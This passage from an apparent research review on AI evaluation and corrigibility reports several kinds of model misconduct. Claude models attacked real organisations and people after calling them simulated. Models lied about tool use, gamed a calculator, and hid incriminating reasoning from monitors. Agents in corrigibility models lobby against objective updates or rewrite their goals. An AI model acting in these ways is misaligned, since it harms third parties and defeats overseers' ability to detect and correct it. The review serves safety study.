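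Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The simulating model could rewind a conversation and try again when the tested model became suspicious, so counting only the final version of each conversation would make awareness look lower.

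Souly and colleagues also separated suspicion of the task from suspicion of the surroundings. They summarised coding tasks that the Institute's staff had given Claude in real use, then reran them in their simulator. With the tasks matched, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated transcript, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still stood out from ordinary use because they involved unusually sensitive and high-stakes work. Suspicion of a task does not spoil a test if the task would seem equally suspicious in real use. But opportunities to sabotage an AI company's safety research are rare in ordinary use, so a model that meets one may have good reason to think it is being tested.

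An automated grader flagged some sessions as sabotage, but people who read a sample of the flagged sessions judged every one in the sample to be a false alarm. This is mildly reassuring about these models, though Souly and colleagues accept that a model that sabotages research only when confident it won't be caught might also have passed.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used extra computation to make tests harder to recognise. Before each step, the simulating model drafts a message or a reply from the simulated software. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft for looking like part of a test, and the simulating model revises it. Each of four drafts goes through two rounds of this, and the copy then picks the one that looks most like real use.

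They then showed the tested model a test transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript 50% of the time.

| Tested model | Standard test judged more realistic | Refined test judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

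For coding tasks, they also ran the models inside the software that programmers use with them. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, but GPT-5.5 still preferred the test transcript only 9% of the time. When they recreated 50 real coding sessions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 preferred the recreation less than 20% of the time with either method. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to parity when they tested older models. The two studies used different simulators and data, but the comparison suggests that simulators may be falling behind the models' ability to recognise them.

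Making the tests more realistic changed the results. In the standard tests, Sonnet 4.6 often received openly harmful requests and refused them. In the realistic tests, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, and the model went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. The standard tests had therefore understated this danger. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the realistic tests. Much of that behaviour had been drastic action nobody had asked for, such as writing to a regulator, and the realistic scenarios lacked the dramatic situations that provoked it.

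Making the tests more realistic also moved them away from the scenarios that the researchers wanted to examine, especially with GPT-5.5. A copy of the tested model helps write the test, so a model that is hiding something might steer the test away from it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

Hibbard and Bostrom both considered an agent that correctly recognises a simulation. In 2026 several Claude models instead mistook real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational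 failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated.

In September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that reading, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

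The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when the signs of reality were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned that course only after an explicit statement that the system was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Its stated belief had little influence on what it did, so correcting the belief would not have been enough.

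In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In a separate incident, an internal research model at first concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, then recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases, so it may have stopped by luck the first time.

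Anthropic found no single cause for this biased reasoning but suggests that training may contribute. Many training environments are simulated, so a model that guesses "simulation" when unsure has usually been right. In a small number of training sessions, Mythos 5 also justified reckless acts by saying that nothing around it was real.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two candidate versions, one with exercises that reward a model for stopping when it cannot complete a task legitimately, and one without them. The second version did slightly worse in simulated tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. The tests had correctly ranked the two versions, but they contained no scenario like the incidents. Such a scenario could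 have shown how much the difference mattered.

### The Institute's study of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 also acted against real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, after stating that the people were simulated. In this case, the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulator and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so a designer who tested the model by questioning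 it would have been misled. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

The researchers then built 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model tried to attack somebody outside the exercise. They also counted how often models wrote that the software's replies were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Stated that replies were fabricated |
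|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate its danger, because the model nearly always stated, correctly, that the replies were fake. The low figures for the newest Claude models may understate the danger, because these models recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from that recognition. GPT-5.5's figure was zero, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier.

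Anthropic's simulation of a similar exercise gave very different rates for the newer models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, and its simulator tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the Claude models in both studies, but neither set of figures can be used to estimate how often harm occurs in real use.

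### Why the error can go either way

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated can draw two different conclusions. It may decide that nobody can get hurt, and become reckless. Or it may decide that somebody is judging its conduct, and become careful. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model holds a belief, $h_1$ the rate of harmful behaviour when it does, and $h_0$ the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

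$$h = s\,h_1 + (1-s)\,h_0$$

Even if $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the same in a test and in real use, $s$ may be very different. The table uses invented figures.

| What the model believes | $h_1$ | $h_0$ | $s$ in test | $s$ in real use | Harm in test | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing here is real | 40% | 1% | 80% | 1% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Somebody is testing my conduct | 0% | 10% | 90% | 5% | 1% | 9.5% |

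The first test overstates the danger more than twentyfold, and the second understates it more than ninefold. A model may hold both beliefs at once, so designers cannot assume that the errors cancel out, and they cannot know which will be larger.

Hibbard's agent would make neither mistake, even if it knew that the people it dealt with were simulated, because its objective gives them the same weight that the deployed agent's objective gives real people. Developers of language models could try to train a similar indifference to whether a situation is simulated, by rewarding a model for acting in every simulation as it should in reality. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of exercises in respecting limits, and this version showed less biased reasoning, with an average score of 2.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1 for the released version. However, Anthropic measured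 this in simulated scenarios too, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Until such training is reliable, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model has said that nothing is real. The 2026 incidents show that a model can wrongly say the same about real people. OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal real use, which would be about 7,600 times in a million tasks.

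## How well simulated deployments have predicted real behaviour

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from records of real use than an invented one. OpenAI uses such records in a method it calls deployment simulation, testing an unreleased model on conversations that people had with an earlier one. Researchers can then measure the same behaviour after release and check whether the simulation was right. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for several of OpenAI's models.

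### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Automated graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
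5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the real rates with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked the old model for the cheapest train to Leeds, and the model looked up the fares. The new model gets the same request. If it invents a fare and says it found the figure online, a grader counts one case of lying about tools. If the grader counts 20 such cases in 100,000 replies, that rate is the forecast.

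The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The results describe ordinary chat, because the sample left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

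Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of these in March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced it in April after making the simulation more realistic. People were already using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### What the forecasts got right

When a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual test uses "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This test covers only nine of the categories. In those nine, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in 7 of 13 (54%). In the one case the simulation got wrong, both methods predicted that sexual content from GPT-5.2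 would fall, but it rose by two thirds.

Three of the usual test's six mistakes concerned extremism. None of the models had failed any extremism prompts, so the test could not detect any change. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the usual test in 9.

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

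That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that preserves this order will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's old rates without any simulation.

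The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

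The best evidence for the method is its forecast of the rate of lying about tools. That rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

### What they got wrong

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The simulation predicted it would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

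They had also registered a stricter comparison in advance, which was whether the forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same as with the previous model. They did not. The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, when a value below 0.05 would usually count as support). The score for each category was

$$L = -\big[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

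where $p$ is the forecast rate, $q$ is the real rate and a lower score is better. The same proportional error costs much more in a common category than in a rare one. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the forecast for extremism by a factor of 3.5, yet the error on fabricated facts cost about 40 times as much. Without that one category, the forecasts would have had the better average. Dropping a category after seeing the results would be cheating, but the verdict did depend heavily on a single bad forecast.

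Predicting no change was also hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation predicted real behaviour better than estimates from challenging prompts did (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

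### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own users, after its release. Let $F$ be the original forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and $R$ the real rate. Then

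$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

The ratio $F/S$ measures the effect of the changed conversations, and $S/R$ measures the effect of the environment. These effects can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 0.75 of the real rate.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

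A later check supports this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next family of models, compared GPT-5.5's simulated and real behaviour in the same way. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, showed no calculator hacking. This result is less reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation nearly missed calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

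Conversations change over time as well as between models. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than it did between that model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts. However, OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions during these periods, so the cause of the weekly variation is uncertain.

Neither ratio can reveal a fault in the graders, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. If they miss half of all lies before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be. Several categories also require a grader to read the model's written reasoning, for example to check whether it identifies a claim as false. If the reasoning left out such evidence, both measured rates would be lower.

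### Searching for unknown misbehaviour

The audit in step three looks for problems that nobody has thought to count. Williams and colleagues could test it on one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so this one success is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer problems.

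They also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the audit of real conversations found none. This limit depends on the sample size. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations should appear about 20 times in 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

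This calculation assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. Even if it does, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could produce an unknown kind of misbehaviour nearly 2,900 times a day without exceeding the limit.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had three of the GPT-5 models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the graders increased the average error for misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

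Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that predictions based on old WildChat conversations had errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges from before people used chatbots as agents, so it contains few situations in which a model could falsely report finishing a long task.

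Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, theirs put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order as Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. This close agreement is surprising because WildChat consists of ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults may predict serious ones, or that everyday faults may strongly influence Petri's scores too. If Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday faults, the agreement is weak evidence about catastrophic behaviour.

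### Whether the models noticed

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from the usual tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

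Similarly, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of cases in real use, compared with 62% to 76% in tests designed to provoke misconduct. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure. These results are consistent with the design of the simulations, in which everything except the last reply comes from a real conversation. Nobody asked GPT-5.2 to compare simulated and real conversations directly, so a model might still be able to tell them apart.

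### Agents that use tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on the live systems would be too risky, so OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the results of the commands.

Williams and colleagues tested simulated deployments on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a language model judge a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. When the simulator, also a language model, had no special help, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The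 judge then chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has compared one simulation of this kind, which replayed earlier sessions, with what happened in real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model, though the rates stayed low. This was not a clean test of forecasting, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

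OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The fifth step works only if developers keep the old simulation running long enough to test its predictions.

### From chatbots to an AGI's objective

To use this method for an AGI, designers would need records of an earlier system doing similar work. The surrogates in Hibbard's design have the same purpose. But people ask a weaker system to do less. If a city's engineers have only asked a chatbot to draft notices about the water supply, the AGI will never have a chance to open a dam in the replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results for successive GPT-5 models, which closely resemble one another, do not show that the method would still work after a sudden increase in what a model can do.

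Deployment simulation also covers only the next reply. Simulating several turns of chat did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, and stopping after one reply keeps small simulation errors from adding up. But the test doesn't show where the reply leads, so it would miss a slow build-up like that of Bostrom's pi machine.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work on its own for long periods misbehaved during limited use by staff in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and found that improving performance on these tests also made the model safer in use.

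The method measures frequent harms much better than rare ones. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate it could measure in its experiments was about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The rare-event methods described earlier could help, but only if the old conversations contain dangerous situations. The check after release cannot help with a catastrophe that people do not survive.

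Designers can choose between two objectives without an accurate forecast of real behaviour, as long as the simulation ranks the objectives correctly. They could train one model on each objective, replay the same situations with both models, and compare the results. If the simulation halves the rate of a behaviour in both models, real rates of 10 and 20 become 5 and 10, and the ranking does not change. OpenAI now compares simulations with each other for this reason.

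OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to put down to chance. Designers choosing between the two on this evidence would pick Astra.

But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of these tasks compared with 2.8%. Both rates were well above the rate in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra's advantage remained when tasks in which either model showed such awareness were left out, and the gap in serious flags grew slightly, from 53% to 57%. However, this check misses any suspicions that a model did not write down. The monitor also relies on a model's reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and in other tests Astra was better than Sol at controlling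 what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating thoughts. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, raised this concern two months before Astra's release. It said it might become more worried about a catastrophe if future models showed far fewer signs of bad intentions, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It argued that testing before release cannot settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

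## Changing the objective after the system is switched on

Hibbard's test selects an initial objective, and how thorough the test must be depends on whether people can safely replace that objective later. If they can, the objective only has to be good enough for them to survive until they find its flaws. Otherwise, the test has to find every serious flaw in advance.

Suppose the designers are choosing between two objectives. Objective A has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, but people can replace it. Objective B has only a 5% chance, but nobody can change it once the system is running. Each year, a flaw in either has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of first appearing in a harmless way, such as an odd plan that an engineer notices. The engineers then fix the flaw if the system has objective A, but they can't if it has objective B.

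If A is flawed, the probability that the flaw causes a disaster before anyone notices it is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%, so A's total risk is about 0.8%. If every replacement also has a 20% chance of being flawed, the total rises to about 0.95%. B's risk is about 2.3% over thirty years and approaches 5% if the system runs indefinitely. A is therefore safer, although it is four times as likely to be flawed. To keep the total risk below 0.1% indefinitely, a test would have to show that B's chance of a flaw is below 0.1%. For A, the chance would only have to be below about 2.6%, if its replacements are sound.

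This advantage disappears without harmless warnings. If such warnings were as rare as disasters, at 2% a year, half of A's flaws would first show up as a disaster, and A's risk would be at least 10%. Holtman warns that people may not survive finding some loopholes, and does not claim that the ability to make corrections removes this danger.

### Conditions for a correctable agent

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist having its objective changed or being switched off. Soares and colleagues set out five conditions in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button, which Holtman and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, take as their starting point:

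- The agent shuts down when people press the button.
- It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
- Any agents that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions pull in opposite directions, as the lobbying for later and earlier presses in Holtman's car factory showed.

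### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman's later design replaces the button with an input terminal, through which authorised people can upload a new objective. The agent has two reward functions. The payload reward function is its current objective, such as building petrol cars, and people can replace it. The container reward function stays the same for the agent's whole life and rewards it for following whichever payload is current, so an agent that protects its objective from change protects the container rather than the payload.

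On its own, this arrangement would be dangerous. The agent could gain a fortune in reward by tricking people into uploading a payload that gives a huge score for every step. Designers could add a penalty for manipulation, but the agent would then have an equally strong motive to find loopholes in the penalty. Holtman instead removes the gain with a balancing term, based on methods that Stuart Armstrong developed. On the step when the payload changes, the container reward is

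$$R_{\text{container}} = R_{\text{new}} + V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

$R_{\text{new}}$ is the new payload's score for that step. $V_{\text{old}}$ is the most reward the agent could expect from then on if it always followed the old payload, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is the same quantity for the new payload. On all other steps, the container reward is the current payload's score.

Suppose people switch the factory from petrol to electric cars with 19 steps left. Ignoring discounting, ten petrol cars a step would have earned 380 under the old payload, and ten electric cars a step will earn 190 under the new one. The balancing term adds 190, so the agent ends up with 380 either way. If it tricked people into uploading a payload worth 1,000 per car, it would earn 190,000 from the cars and lose 189,620 through the balancing term, which again leaves 380. Lobbying reduces the agent's output by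 one petrol car per step and gains it nothing.

Holtman simulated agents with and without the layer at eight levels of lobbying power, from 0 to 5. Without the layer, the agent lobbied at every level above 0, and at the highest levels people never made the update. With the layer, all eight runs were identical. The agent built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the update and built electric cars from then on.

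The layer does not check whether what people ask for is good. If they later changed their minds and uploaded the petrol payload again, the agent would go back to petrol cars, whatever the effect on the climate.

### What Holtman proves about the layer

Holtman proves two properties. The first, S1, is that the agent always takes the action it would take if its current payload were permanent. This requires the terminal to record the previous payload correctly, so that the agent can tell when the payload has changed.

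S1 gives people full performance from the current objective, but it also makes the agent plan as though no update will ever come. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government office that keeps awarding a grant until the day the policy changes. In one simulation, just before the update, the agent stopped production to build extra equipment for petrol cars and then never used it. In another, the equipment for electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent serviced it at step 3. The agent skipped the service, and after the breakdown it could do nothing useful for the rest of the run.

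Adding to the payload a large penalty for losing the ability to build electric cars fixed this. A broader penalty could cover many possible future objectives, much as Turner and colleagues' method preserves an agent's ability to earn many kinds of reward, but it would protect only abilities related to objectives that somebody had thought to include.

The second property, S2, is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. For S2 to hold, the basic design must meet the condition for S1, and the copies of these signals inside the agent's computer must affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman also describes a learning agent that satisfies S2 from the moment people switch it on, however little it knows. A new agent could not guarantee from the start that it would never break a vase, because it may not know which actions break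 vases. S2 concerns the agent's own calculations, so errors in a simulated world do not undermine it.

But indifference to the signals does not stop all manipulation. In a second version of the factory, people assume there is a fault when they find that an update has had no effect. After three more steps of unwanted petrol cars, they disable the petrol-car equipment. The agent can lobby to delay this too.

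| Lobbying power | No layer, first factory | Layer, first factory | Layer, second factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not lobby | Does not lobby | Does not lobby |
| 0.2 | Lobbies | Does not lobby | Does not lobby |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Lobbies | Does not lobby | Lobbies |
| 1 to 5 | Lobbies | Does not lobby | Does not lobby |

The lobbying in the second factory follows from S1. The agent plans as though it will keep building petrol cars after the update. It therefore expects people to disable its equipment then, and delays the update to postpone this. A more powerful agent plans to lobby after the update, when people are about to act. By then it has the new payload, so it never carries out the plan.

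Holtman finds it encouraging that the layer works better for the most powerful agents. I am less encouraged, because an agent that gradually grows more capable would first pass through the middle range. Holtman also points out that the incentive remains in an agent with nothing left to learn, so better training would not remove it.

The two properties don't cover every failure. The agent might dismantle the terminal for spare parts, build other agents that have no terminal, or scrap equipment that its current payload doesn't need. Somebody might also bribe or blackmail it into leaving the terminal unprotected. Extra safeguards exist for some of these failures, but Holtman considers others much harder to prevent.

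### Correcting agents that learn their goals

The balancing term needs an agent that can calculate how much utility it would get under each of two written objectives. A language model has no place where developers could add the term. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that acquire values over time and whose existing values may lead them to manipulate that process. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, but noted that nobody yet knew of general agents with the required features.

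Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning for later steps. Because the prediction already assumes that updates are prevented, the agent gains nothing by actually preventing them. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models. Hudson applied it to the language models through the prompt, so that result is weaker evidence about goals that a model has acquired in training.

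Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully corrigible in one round of an off-switch game. Over longer periods, the proof only limits the probability of a violation, and only if the agent's learned estimates and planning are nearly correct. Designers would have to show that both stay nearly correct in the real world, which is difficult for the same reasons it is hard to show that a simulator is accurate.

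### Would an agent rewrite its own objective?

An agent that can edit its own program might change its objective without anyone asking. The coffee robot, for example, could give itself the top score for every step whether or not it brought coffee.

Hibbard proves that a certain kind of agent would not change its objective. He treats the agent as a rule that chooses, at each step, an action and the rule to use at the next step. It picks the pair with the highest value according to its present utility function. Switching to another rule could be strictly better only if that rule beat the original after at least one possible observation. No rule can, because the original already picks the best action and the best successor in every situation.

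The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches rules only for a strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops the last assumption and shows that even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, any change it makes is harmless by the standard of its original utility function. It also shows that this result depends on how the agent evaluates a change.

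| How the agent evaluates a rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| By its current objective, allowing for how the rewrite will change its later actions | It keeps its objective |
| By its current objective, but as if its later actions would stay the same | It is indifferent and may damage itself by accident |
| By the objective it will have afterwards | It gives itself the top score for everything |

One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command to replace its utility function. If the program evaluates the future with the new function, it uses the command and no longer has a reason to win. If it uses the old function, it predicts that the change would make it play worse chess, so it leaves the function alone. Designers could put such a command into a simulated world and see whether the agent uses it.

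An agent that protects its objective will do so even if the objective is bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist when its designers try to correct a mistake in the initial function. If its objective is supposed to change as it learns, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This is a problem for Hibbard, whose preferred agent would keep relearning human values. Holtman's layer offers a way around the problem, because the agent protects the container utility function while the payload utility function inside it changes.

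### Promises, threats and rival agents

Hibbard's assumption that nobody else can read the agent's program matters most when there are other powerful agents. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might change its objective so that others believe its promises and threats. They give three conditions that probably cover most such cases:

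1. The AGI expects the change to leave it better off by the standard of its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

They illustrate this with a game in which a person called Alice can be nice or mean to the AGI. Suppose her niceness is worth 10 to the AGI, and it promises her a reward for being nice that would reduce its utility by 3. Once she has been nice, the AGI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean and the AGI gets 0. But if the AGI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise reduces its utility by 5, Alice can see that it will keep its promise. She is then nice, and the AGI gets 7 by its old utility function.

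This does not contradict Hibbard's proof, since Alice can read the program, but it shows how much the proof depends on secrecy. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain because, as Miller and colleagues note, an agent's actions reveal a good deal about its goals. Their argument rests on examples like this one, not on experiments. For now, it applies more to agents with written objectives, because a rival would find it hard to verify the goals of a large trained network.

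A series of such changes could also turn an objective into its opposite. In another example, an AGI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to weight the two goals equally. They then meet a stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree because, under their shared objective, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AGI has freely chosen each change and now works against its original goal. It could have prevented this by refusing any change that was worse by its original standard, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

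A simulation with one AGI and no rivals would show none of this. The agent would keep its objective in every run, perhaps only because nobody had offered it a bargain. People who can switch it off may already give it some reason to bargain, but rivals could offer or threaten far more. Hibbard's simulated world would probably have this gap, because it is learned from data collected when the only AGIs are the isolated surrogates.

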